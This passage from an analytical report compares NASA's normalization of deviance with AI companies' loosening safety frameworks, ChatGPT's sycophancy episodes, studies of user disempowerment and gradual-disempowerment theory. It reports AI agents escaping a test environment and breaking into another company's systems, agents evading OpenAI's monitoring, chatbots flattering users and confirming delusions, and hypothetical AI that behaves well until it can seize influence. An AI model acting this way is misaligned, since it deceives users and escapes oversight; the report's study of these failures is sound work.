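After Challenger, the Presidential Commission called for a central safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety staff. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at each space centre still got their funding from the activities they oversaw.

The Columbia accident is good evidence that NASA could learn about one dangerous part and still repeat the behaviour with another. It is weaker evidence for Vaughan's explanation, because she worked on the investigation. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the chapter of the investigation board's report that compares Columbia with Challenger, so the board's agreement with her isn't an independent check.

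The main criticism of Vaughan's account, made by the sociologist Charles Perrow in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, is that it attributes to culture what people with power chose to do. His objection fits the night before Challenger's launch well, since managers heard their engineers' advice and overruled it. Vaughan's account better explains the preceding years, when many of the engineers also thought it was safe to keep flying.

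The record also conflicts with some of Vaughan's details. She writes that NASA staff believed they had followed all the rules. But NASA's rules required managers to report launch constraints to a higher level, and they didn't report this one. She also writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem, but the head of the astronaut office called it "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Ordinary concealment may therefore have mattered more than she allows.

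### The comparison with AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, by Emilio Barkett and colleagues, compares AI companies with the organizations behind Challenger and two other disasters. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had come to handle faults with informal workarounds. Boeing had gradually given more authority to software that relied on a single sensor before two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. The paper identifies four mechanisms.

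| Mechanism | In the earlier disasters | In AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launches were behind schedule | Companies race one another, and the United States races China |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight made the next easier to approve | Passing tests and releasing models without disaster count as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy | Information about faults at Three Mile Island didn't reach people who could act on it | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
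| Weakened outside oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies write, test and enforce their own safety rules |

The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is. Barkett and colleagues chose the three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which happens only after a disaster, so the comparison leaves out organizations that had the same four mechanisms but no accident.

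Suppose three of 100 organizations have a disaster, and all three show the four mechanisms. If 80 of the other 97 also show all four, an organization with them has a disaster risk of 3 in 83, or about 4%. If only two of the others do, the risk is 3 in 5, or 60%. Studying only the three disasters wouldn't reveal which risk is correct. The paper acknowledges that its cases show how these mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure.

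AI companies also differ from NASA. They employ people to study this kind of failure, and they publish some of their mistakes. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a report on AI agents that had escaped from a test environment the month before and broken into another company's systems. Publishing mistakes doesn't make a company safe, but it gives outsiders far more information than they had about the O-rings before 1986.

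Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test. Companies that are learning should change their rules when they get new information about safety, while companies that are normalizing risk should loosen theirs in response to competition. The published versions of the rules make it possible to try this test.

### Anthropic's rules, version by version

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set a fixed baseline, at least on paper. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

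The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes every revision up to July 2026. The last column of the table is a judgement of each revision's effect, and it often differs from Anthropic's own description.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allows longer gaps between evaluations and drops fixed test methods, but adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Loosened testing, tightened coverage |
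| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Tightened and loosened |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the unilateral commitment to pause, but requires public safety goals and regular risk reports | Loosened the central rule, tightened disclosure |
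| 3.1, April 2026 | Defines more precisely what counts as a doubling of AI progress, and confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Mostly clarified |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic says it fits the threat better, which leaves the direction unclear |
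| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold and shows full risk reports to fewer staff, but requires Anthropic to disclose that it has removed material | Mostly loosened, partly tightened |

Anthropic's policy revision of October 2024 most resembles NASA's behaviour, though on a small scale. In two cases, Anthropic broke a rule, judged the risk to be minimal and then relaxed the rule. It admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. Some evaluations also weren't designed to establish a safety buffer that the old policy called for, and the new policy dropped the specific buffer.

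But its reasons were plausible. Staff had been rushing their tests to meet the deadline, and nobody knew how to calculate the buffer with confidence. The new version also required the company to make the case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, whereas at NASA the burden of proof had shifted to those who thought the shuttle was unsafe.

The insider exemption of May 2025 is harder to classify. Anthropic argued that theft by a few skilled employees wouldn't add much to the risks in question. However, it dropped the demanding requirement to guard against such theft in the same month that it first put the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, into use. It may have found a mistake in the rule or just found it inconvenient. The changelog gives a technical reason but cites no new evidence.

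Version 3.4 changes what counts as a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research, but progress would otherwise have halved because other improvements had run out. The overall pace stays the same, and Anthropic now says this wouldn't cross the threshold, because steady progress may continue without running out of control. The revised rule measures total progress rather than AI's contribution to it, so people could come to depend heavily on AI to do the research before the threshold is crossed.

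### The decision to drop the pause

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't.

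Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead and no rival will soon catch up. It also promises a delay if every rival that has such a model, or is about to have one, has strong safeguards, and in that case it must at least match them. Neither promise applies if a single careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations, but the policy doesn't require one.

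Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but the results didn't show whether the models could help someone make a weapon. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and US policy had shifted toward competitiveness. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve some safeguards for more powerful models. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

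These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the chance to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but it would apply to almost any costly safety rule in a competitive industry. It also depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, which outsiders can't easily measure.

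By Barkett and colleagues' test, the decision looks partly like learning and partly like normalization. The ambiguity of the thresholds was new information about safety testing, but the other two reasons concern politics and competition. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The timing supports both readings too. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that its latest model had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It had concluded that the model was below the threshold but still published a report on the model's risks.

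Comparing risks with those of competitors creates another moving baseline. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts 5% more risk than the other's latest model posed. After ten releases, the accepted risk is about 1.6 times the original level (1.05¹⁰), though no release looked much worse than the one before. Anthropic's policy provides some protection against this by requiring its risk reports to assess total risk as well as added risk. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

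### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main rivals had already made their rules depend on competitors. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if the remaining risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The second version, from April 2025, allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

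The 2025 version also loosened the rules by removing persuasion from the list of risks that could block a release and leaving it to other company policies. OpenAI did add new areas of research, such as models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards, but it didn't set equally firm limits for them.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The February 2025 version tightened the framework by recommending a level of security for each dangerous capability, but Google warned that it might not adopt these measures unless other developers did the same. In September 2025 Google DeepMind tightened the framework again. It added harmful manipulation to its list of risks, a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own, and extended the framework to models that might resist human control.

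By February 2026, all three companies had reserved the right to do less on safety if their competitors did less, so each could cite the others as a reason. This pattern fits the predictions about competition in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* better than most of the individual edits do.

### Drift and open revision

Anthropic's safety policy has changed through both gradual drift and open revision. Its exception for competition grew over several versions. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, the company said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Sixteen months later, competition was a central reason for rewriting the policy. Anyone who compared each version only with the one before it could have underestimated how much the policy was changing.

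However, the largest change came in a single announced step. Anthropic said that the industry needed stronger safeguards than the company was prepared to promise alone. It didn't claim that the danger had become acceptable, as NASA's managers had done with erosion. Its position is closer to a conscious decision to accept a risk than to the sincere belief in safety that Vaughan describes. Such a decision can still be wrong, but critics can dispute the stated reasons.

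NASA's senior managers didn't know about the O-ring launch constraint or its six waivers. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps its earlier policies online and publishes marked-up comparisons for several of them. Readers can use the old versions as a fixed baseline, and methods for comparing versions over time can make the total change easier to see.

### Objections and outside checks

People noticed the end of the pause commitment immediately. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its promises. Some concluded that safety commitments by AI companies were worthless. One commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the old policy as depending on what other companies did. The 2024 footnote shows that the commitment wasn't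 entirely unconditional, but little in the opening pages suggested this.

The most visible protest came nine months later, on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organizers also cited the decision to drop the pause commitments. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and people who want AI to develop faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

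The statement showed that objectors could find one another and act together, but it had little immediate effect on the company's finances. Anthropic sold shares to the public the next day, and the price rose 17% by the close, according to the Associated Press. Investors may have disagreed with the statement or cared more about profits. By then, nobody had forced Anthropic to restore the pause.

New laws make it harder to change safety rules quietly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. A company that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1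 million.

These laws help outsiders notice a change and compare it with earlier promises. But companies largely decide how strict their own frameworks are, so they can loosen their rules if they do so openly. Starting in 2028, Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of the largest developers.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but don't report to its managers, address structural secrecy more directly. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups that let it redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

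Close access to an AI company has already led to a correction. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported several ways OpenAI's AI agents could avoid the company's monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

NASA's outside safety panel was independent too, but it visited only occasionally and depended on engineers to tell it what was serious. Evaluators who work inside a company every day should find more, but they still depend on the company for access and can't stop a release. Boisjoly had all the access he needed in 1986, but other people made the decision to launch.

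## Chatbots: when users approve of the influence

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Some expert testers thought the new version felt "slightly off", but other tests looked good, and the company released it. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update as users complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly sycophantic, telling them what they wanted to hear.

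Disapproval seemed to have worked, but other users had liked the new version. In August, many people protested when OpenAI took GPT-4o away. People are unlikely to object to a harmful influence while they enjoy it, and their approval may help strengthen it.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

Before releasing the April update, OpenAI tried it on a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to praise people and keep them talking. OpenAI had told developers in its own guidelines to avoid sycophancy, but it had no test for it that could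 have shown whether the team was right.

The update finished rolling out on Friday 25 April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company had concluded that the update's behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

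It isn't clear why people in the trial liked a version that others soon ridiculed. The loudest critics may not have been typical users. Or flattery may be pleasant to receive but look foolish when a stranger gets it. People in the trial mostly saw ChatGPT praise their own ideas, but once users posted their conversations, everyone could see it praising other people's bad ideas.

OpenAI traced the problem to training. ChatGPT's models learn partly from reward signals, which score their replies and make high-scoring kinds of reply more common. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

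A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a reply's score is

(1 − w)Q + wA,

where Q is its quality, A is how much users like it, and w is the weight on users' approval. A candid reply has a Q of 0.9 and an A of 0.6. A flattering one has a Q of 0.6 and an A of 0.95.

| Weight on approval | Score of candid reply | Score of flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
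| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves the candid reply ahead, so testing that change alone might not reveal a problem. Raising it again to 0.6 puts the flattering reply ahead. Real training involves many more signals and shifts a model's behavior more smoothly, but small changes can add up in the same way.

### The sycophantic update that stayed

If OpenAI had made ChatGPT more flattering over many updates, users might never have forced the company to back down. Something close to this had already happened. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the late March version that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because an older one would have been worse at maths, science and coding. It remained the default until August.

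The backlash therefore reversed the latest step but not the one before it, as one would expect if users were comparing ChatGPT with the version they had used the week before. The first signs of trouble had reached Altman in March, when people emailed him to praise ChatGPT for understanding them as no person ever had.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, but they make it hard to treat the March version as merely annoying.

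Slower change would probably have met less opposition, but perhaps still some. Some users check ChatGPT against things they already know, pretend to be someone else, or compare releases, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). Praise for a soggy cereal cafe would also look silly even if ChatGPT had become this flattering gradually.

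Sycophancy doesn't seem to have been rising unnoticed for long before April. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured sycophancy in models with different release dates. All of them were sycophantic, but the slight upward trend after 2024 wasn't significant. Even if the trend were real, models would take about ten years at that rate to become as sycophantic as the most flattering chatbots in the study's experiment, which didn't polarize people's choices. Sycophancy may still have risen and fallen between updates of a single product, which a comparison across models could miss.

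### The protests to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 flattered people less and pushed back more against delusions. Users protested within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through "some of the darkest periods of my life". Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

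In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many users also resented having no choice, and posts about this more often used the language of rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

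Users got their way in both April and August, but the second time they were resisting a change that had probably made ChatGPT safer. A team of Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had begun to offer friendlier personalities. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reported that more and more AI companies seemed to be moving in the same direction that autumn.

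*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) includes one researcher's warning that the attachment itself is a safety problem, because a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its removal, even if nobody intends this. But the protesters also had ordinary complaints. One said GPT-4o had been a partner in a creative business and had vanished without notice. Drawing on a larger collection of posts, Wu argues in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) that a technically newer model may not replace what people valued in the old one.

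OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o was slower and succeeded. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive conversations, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. It then made the newer models warmer. In January 2026 it gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o. OpenAI went ahead even though users protested again, sending thousands of messages about the model during a podcast with Altman, according to Fortune (2026).

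OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure was low partly because OpenAI had stopped making the model the default and required people to pay to use it. Withdrawing the model gradually left fewer people with a reason to object to a step that may well have protected people, though better replacements may have mattered as much as the slow pace.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

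Public protests reveal little about what happens in private conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team used AI models to classify and summarize the conversations, which protected users' privacy.

The researchers define people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had actually happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

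To see how users felt about such conversations, they examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table combines the results. The ratings in the fourth column are for conversations with moderate or severe potential.

| What the AI might distort | Example of severe potential | Share of conversations with severe potential | Ratings where there was potential | Ratings where there were signs of actual distortion |
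|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | Above average | Well below average |

Severe cases were rare, at 0.076% of conversations, but at 100 million conversations a day that would be 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

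The ratings show that disapproval is likely to fail when users don't see that something has gone wrong. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written for them, regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me". Users who had come to believe in a conspiracy mostly went on believing in it, and they gave the conversations good ratings. The contrast is partly a product of the method, because the researchers used regret as a sign that someone's actions had been distorted, and people who express regret naturally give poor ratings. This doesn't affect the high ratings for distorted beliefs.

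Over the year of ratings, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift toward riskier topics doesn't explain the whole increase, because the share also rose within those topics. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Anthropic had released new models in May, but the rise took several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

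The measurements are also approximate. More than 95% of the AI's classifications were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error can mean rating a mild case as moderate.

### How approval can feed back into training

If developers reward a model for replies that people like, and people like replies that distort their beliefs, training will make such replies more common. The affected users then can't be relied on to prompt a correction, because each thumbs up they give counts as evidence that the model is working well. In the five-link account of disapproval, they may notice the chatbot's influence but judge it good.

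How strongly this happens depends on how developers use the ratings. Many train a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would choose, and use its scores as rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer. Having more answers to choose from did not much change how often the pick was disempowering. The preference model therefore neither amplified nor corrected users' taste for such replies.

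OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people later regret what they did on a chatbot's advice. It would help less when someone learns something false from a chatbot and, a year later, still believes it and is grateful to have learned it.

High ratings don't prove harm. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may really want to defer to an AI, much as patients defer to doctors. To find out whether repeated use changes people for the worse, researchers need to compare similar people who use different chatbots.

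### Controlled studies of repeated use

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran such a comparison with 1,364 Americans. Over three weeks, most had 12 conversations about personal problems with a chatbot that either agreed with them (the sycophantic version), stayed neutral or challenged them. The rest had no chatbot. The table compares users of the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, and also gives the differences in standard deviations (SD).

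| Outcome | Result with the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | Weaker by 0.37 points out of 7 (0.19 SD) |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 (0.20 SD lower) |
| How much better other people understood them than the chatbot did | 0.13 points, against 0.56 (0.25 SD smaller) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
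| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

These effects are small, and they don't look much like cumulative drift. The weaker preference for friends and family appeared early and persisted. But the feeling of being understood kept growing over the three weeks, even though the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations. Nobody yet knows whether the other effects would grow over months or years.

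The design also made differences easier to find. People discussed questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep, and the researchers removed leftover validation from the neutral chatbot's replies. An ordinary chatbot would probably have differed less from the sycophantic one.

In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it often said it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it had given the most useful advice. Nearly half of the participants preferred a chatbot that didn't simply agree with them.

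Other trials have found little or no harm. OpenAI and researchers at MIT had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for a month, and the kinds of chatbot and conversation they assigned made no significant difference to people's mental and social outcomes, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average, but they had chosen to use it more, and lonely people may turn to chatbots more often. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being, but it also followed people who had chosen how much to use them.

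A chatbot can also do good if its designers aim for that. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, a well-being app. By the end, Flourish users reported positive emotions 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group's, and their loneliness had fallen faster.

Asking users whether they have regrets may not reveal much. In the trial in *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used personalized chatbots had no more regrets about what they had shared or decided than people who used an ordinary one. All groups came to see their chatbot as more competent over time. These results could mean that personalization did no harm or that people didn't notice its effects.

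People can miss changes in a chatbot. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), chatbots shifted toward their users' opinions during conversations, and the users perceived a much smaller shift than the researchers measured. Users also rated personalized and standard chatbots as about equally sycophantic.

### Whether changed opinions last

Writing assistants can shift opinions without any conversation. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, people wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of an issue. Both their texts and their answers to a follow-up survey leaned toward that side. Because the survey came straight after the task, it doesn't show whether the change in their opinions lasted.

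Persuasion studies with later follow-ups suggest that some effects last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants talked with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), which reports a much larger set of political experiments, found that roughly 40% of the immediate effect remained after a month.

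The difference matters for slow change. Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by s points, a share p of the effect survives each month, and the person has one such conversation a month. The total shift approaches

s/(1 − p).

If s is 10 and p is 0.4, the total shift levels off at about 17 points, however many years the conversations continue. With four conversations a month and the same rate of fading, it would level off at about 49 points. If nothing fades, every conversation adds another 10 points until the person has no further to move. The formula assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful, and neither study tested repeated persuasion over months.

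### When every reply is acceptable

Li, Jiang and Liu argue that developers can't show that prolonged use is safe by checking replies one at a time. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation, so a reviewer would approve it. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same explanation until the person finds it hard to consider others.

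The paper calls the neglect of such harms "trajectory neglect". It is a position paper with no new data, and it says the example doesn't show how often this happens. Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab that tested GPT-5, praised the model's specific advice to people with mental health problems, but told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it still couldn't detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

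Li and colleagues also warn against treating every change in a user as damage. "Advice is often intended to change beliefs or actions", they write, and a good assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. The Costello experiment is an example, since few people would call it harmful to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. Researchers therefore have to say which outcome would be bad, and why, before they look for it. They can also ask whether users understood the purpose of the advice, considered alternatives and felt able to refuse it.

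Choosing the outcome in advance gives researchers a baseline that doesn't change with users' tastes, but people can still disagree about whether a change in that outcome is good or bad. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people became slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Most of us would count that as a loss, but someone who had felt misunderstood for years might say the chatbot had shown them what to expect from a friend.

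Following people for months is expensive and requires collecting intimate conversations, which could become a form of surveillance. Li and colleagues would ask for more evidence about a chatbot that serves as a personal adviser than about a tool for a single task. Outsiders will also need access to the models. They can't run such a study on the later version of GPT-4o that people campaigned to keep because, as Wu notes, OpenAI never released a fixed copy of it.

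## Growing dependence on AI across society, and the opposition it has met

Someone who relies too much on a chatbot still lives among institutions that need people, such as companies, parliaments and armies. Some researchers fear that AI could end that need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually and permanently lose their influence over society as a result, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

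Whether this happens depends partly on whether people object in time. By late 2026 many Americans opposed AI in polls, local politics and schools, so we can look at what they do and don't object to.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

People influence institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey orders. This source of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

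AI could weaken the pressure people exert as consumers and as workers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of the US economy and pay for work at about 60%, a share that had barely changed in over a century. Most people therefore get their money from work, and companies earn much of theirs by selling people what they want. If AI does most of the work, people will have less to spend, companies will have less reason to please them, and a strike will no longer stop production.

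Governments would then collect more of their taxes from AI companies and less from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which rely on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, uses the same comparison to argue that governments should introduce such a tax before they lose the incentive. But oil wealth doesn't always lead governments to ignore their citizens. Norway remains a responsive democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found oil.

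Harmful ideas have so far needed human followers to survive, so a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on much of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even if it did people no good.

Nobody has to want this outcome, because each replacement can make sense by itself. Suppose 100 organizations can each replace some staff with AI. Each replacement saves the organization 3 units but does 5 units of damage to people's influence. That damage is spread evenly over all 100 organizations, so each loses 0.05. Every organization therefore gains 2.95 by replacing its own staff, whatever the others do. Once all of them have done so, each has saved 3 and lost 5, a net loss of 2.

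Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and those laws increase their profits. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Government support lets people who have lost their jobs to AI pay their bills, but it makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

A simple formula shows how much this feedback could matter. Suppose AI directly costs people d points of influence over the economy and d points over the state, and each point they lose in one area costs them another f points in the other. The total loss in each area, x, is then d + fx, so

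x = d/(1 − f).

If d is 10, people lose 20 points in each area when f is 0.5 and 100 points when f is 0.9. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument in words and don't estimate f, though their conclusion depends heavily on it.

Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people have little say but may live comfortably, or even get richer. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment isn't obviously a disaster, since many English landowners still lived well after losing much of their power during the industrial revolution. But those landowners could rely on laws and courts that other people ran, and it is less clear who would protect people's property once AI did most of the governing.

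### Earlier accounts of slow failure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar process six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. As institutions rely more on AI, they could get better at meeting their targets while serving people less well. The police might hide their failures and suppress complaints. Institutions would then treat public disapproval as a number to reduce instead of a warning to act on.

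Christiano also describes a faster failure, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until people can no longer recover from a breakdown. People might not respond to this danger without a clear warning, such as a serious but survivable accident. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never experience a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to fix the underlying problem.

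In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) names the two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's gradual route therefore ends in an event that everyone would notice, but by then it would be too late to object. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual route that doesn't require such an event.

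### Would people have to miss it?

Kulveit and colleagues say people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and stop it. In the milder version, growth and rising incomes could hide the loss of influence, so people might see the change and approve of it.

Most of their argument would still hold if everyone understood the danger. In the example with 100 organizations, each could see the whole calculation and still gain by replacing its staff. Later, when strikes are no longer effective, a government with advanced AI might also predict protests and break them up early. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people who delegate decisions lose the skills they would need to challenge them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible end state in which people keep their formal authority but can no longer change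 anything important.

Christiano expects many people to sense that something has gone wrong. They may push for reform without a clear idea of what to change. Some countries may slow AI down and fall behind economically and militarily as a result.

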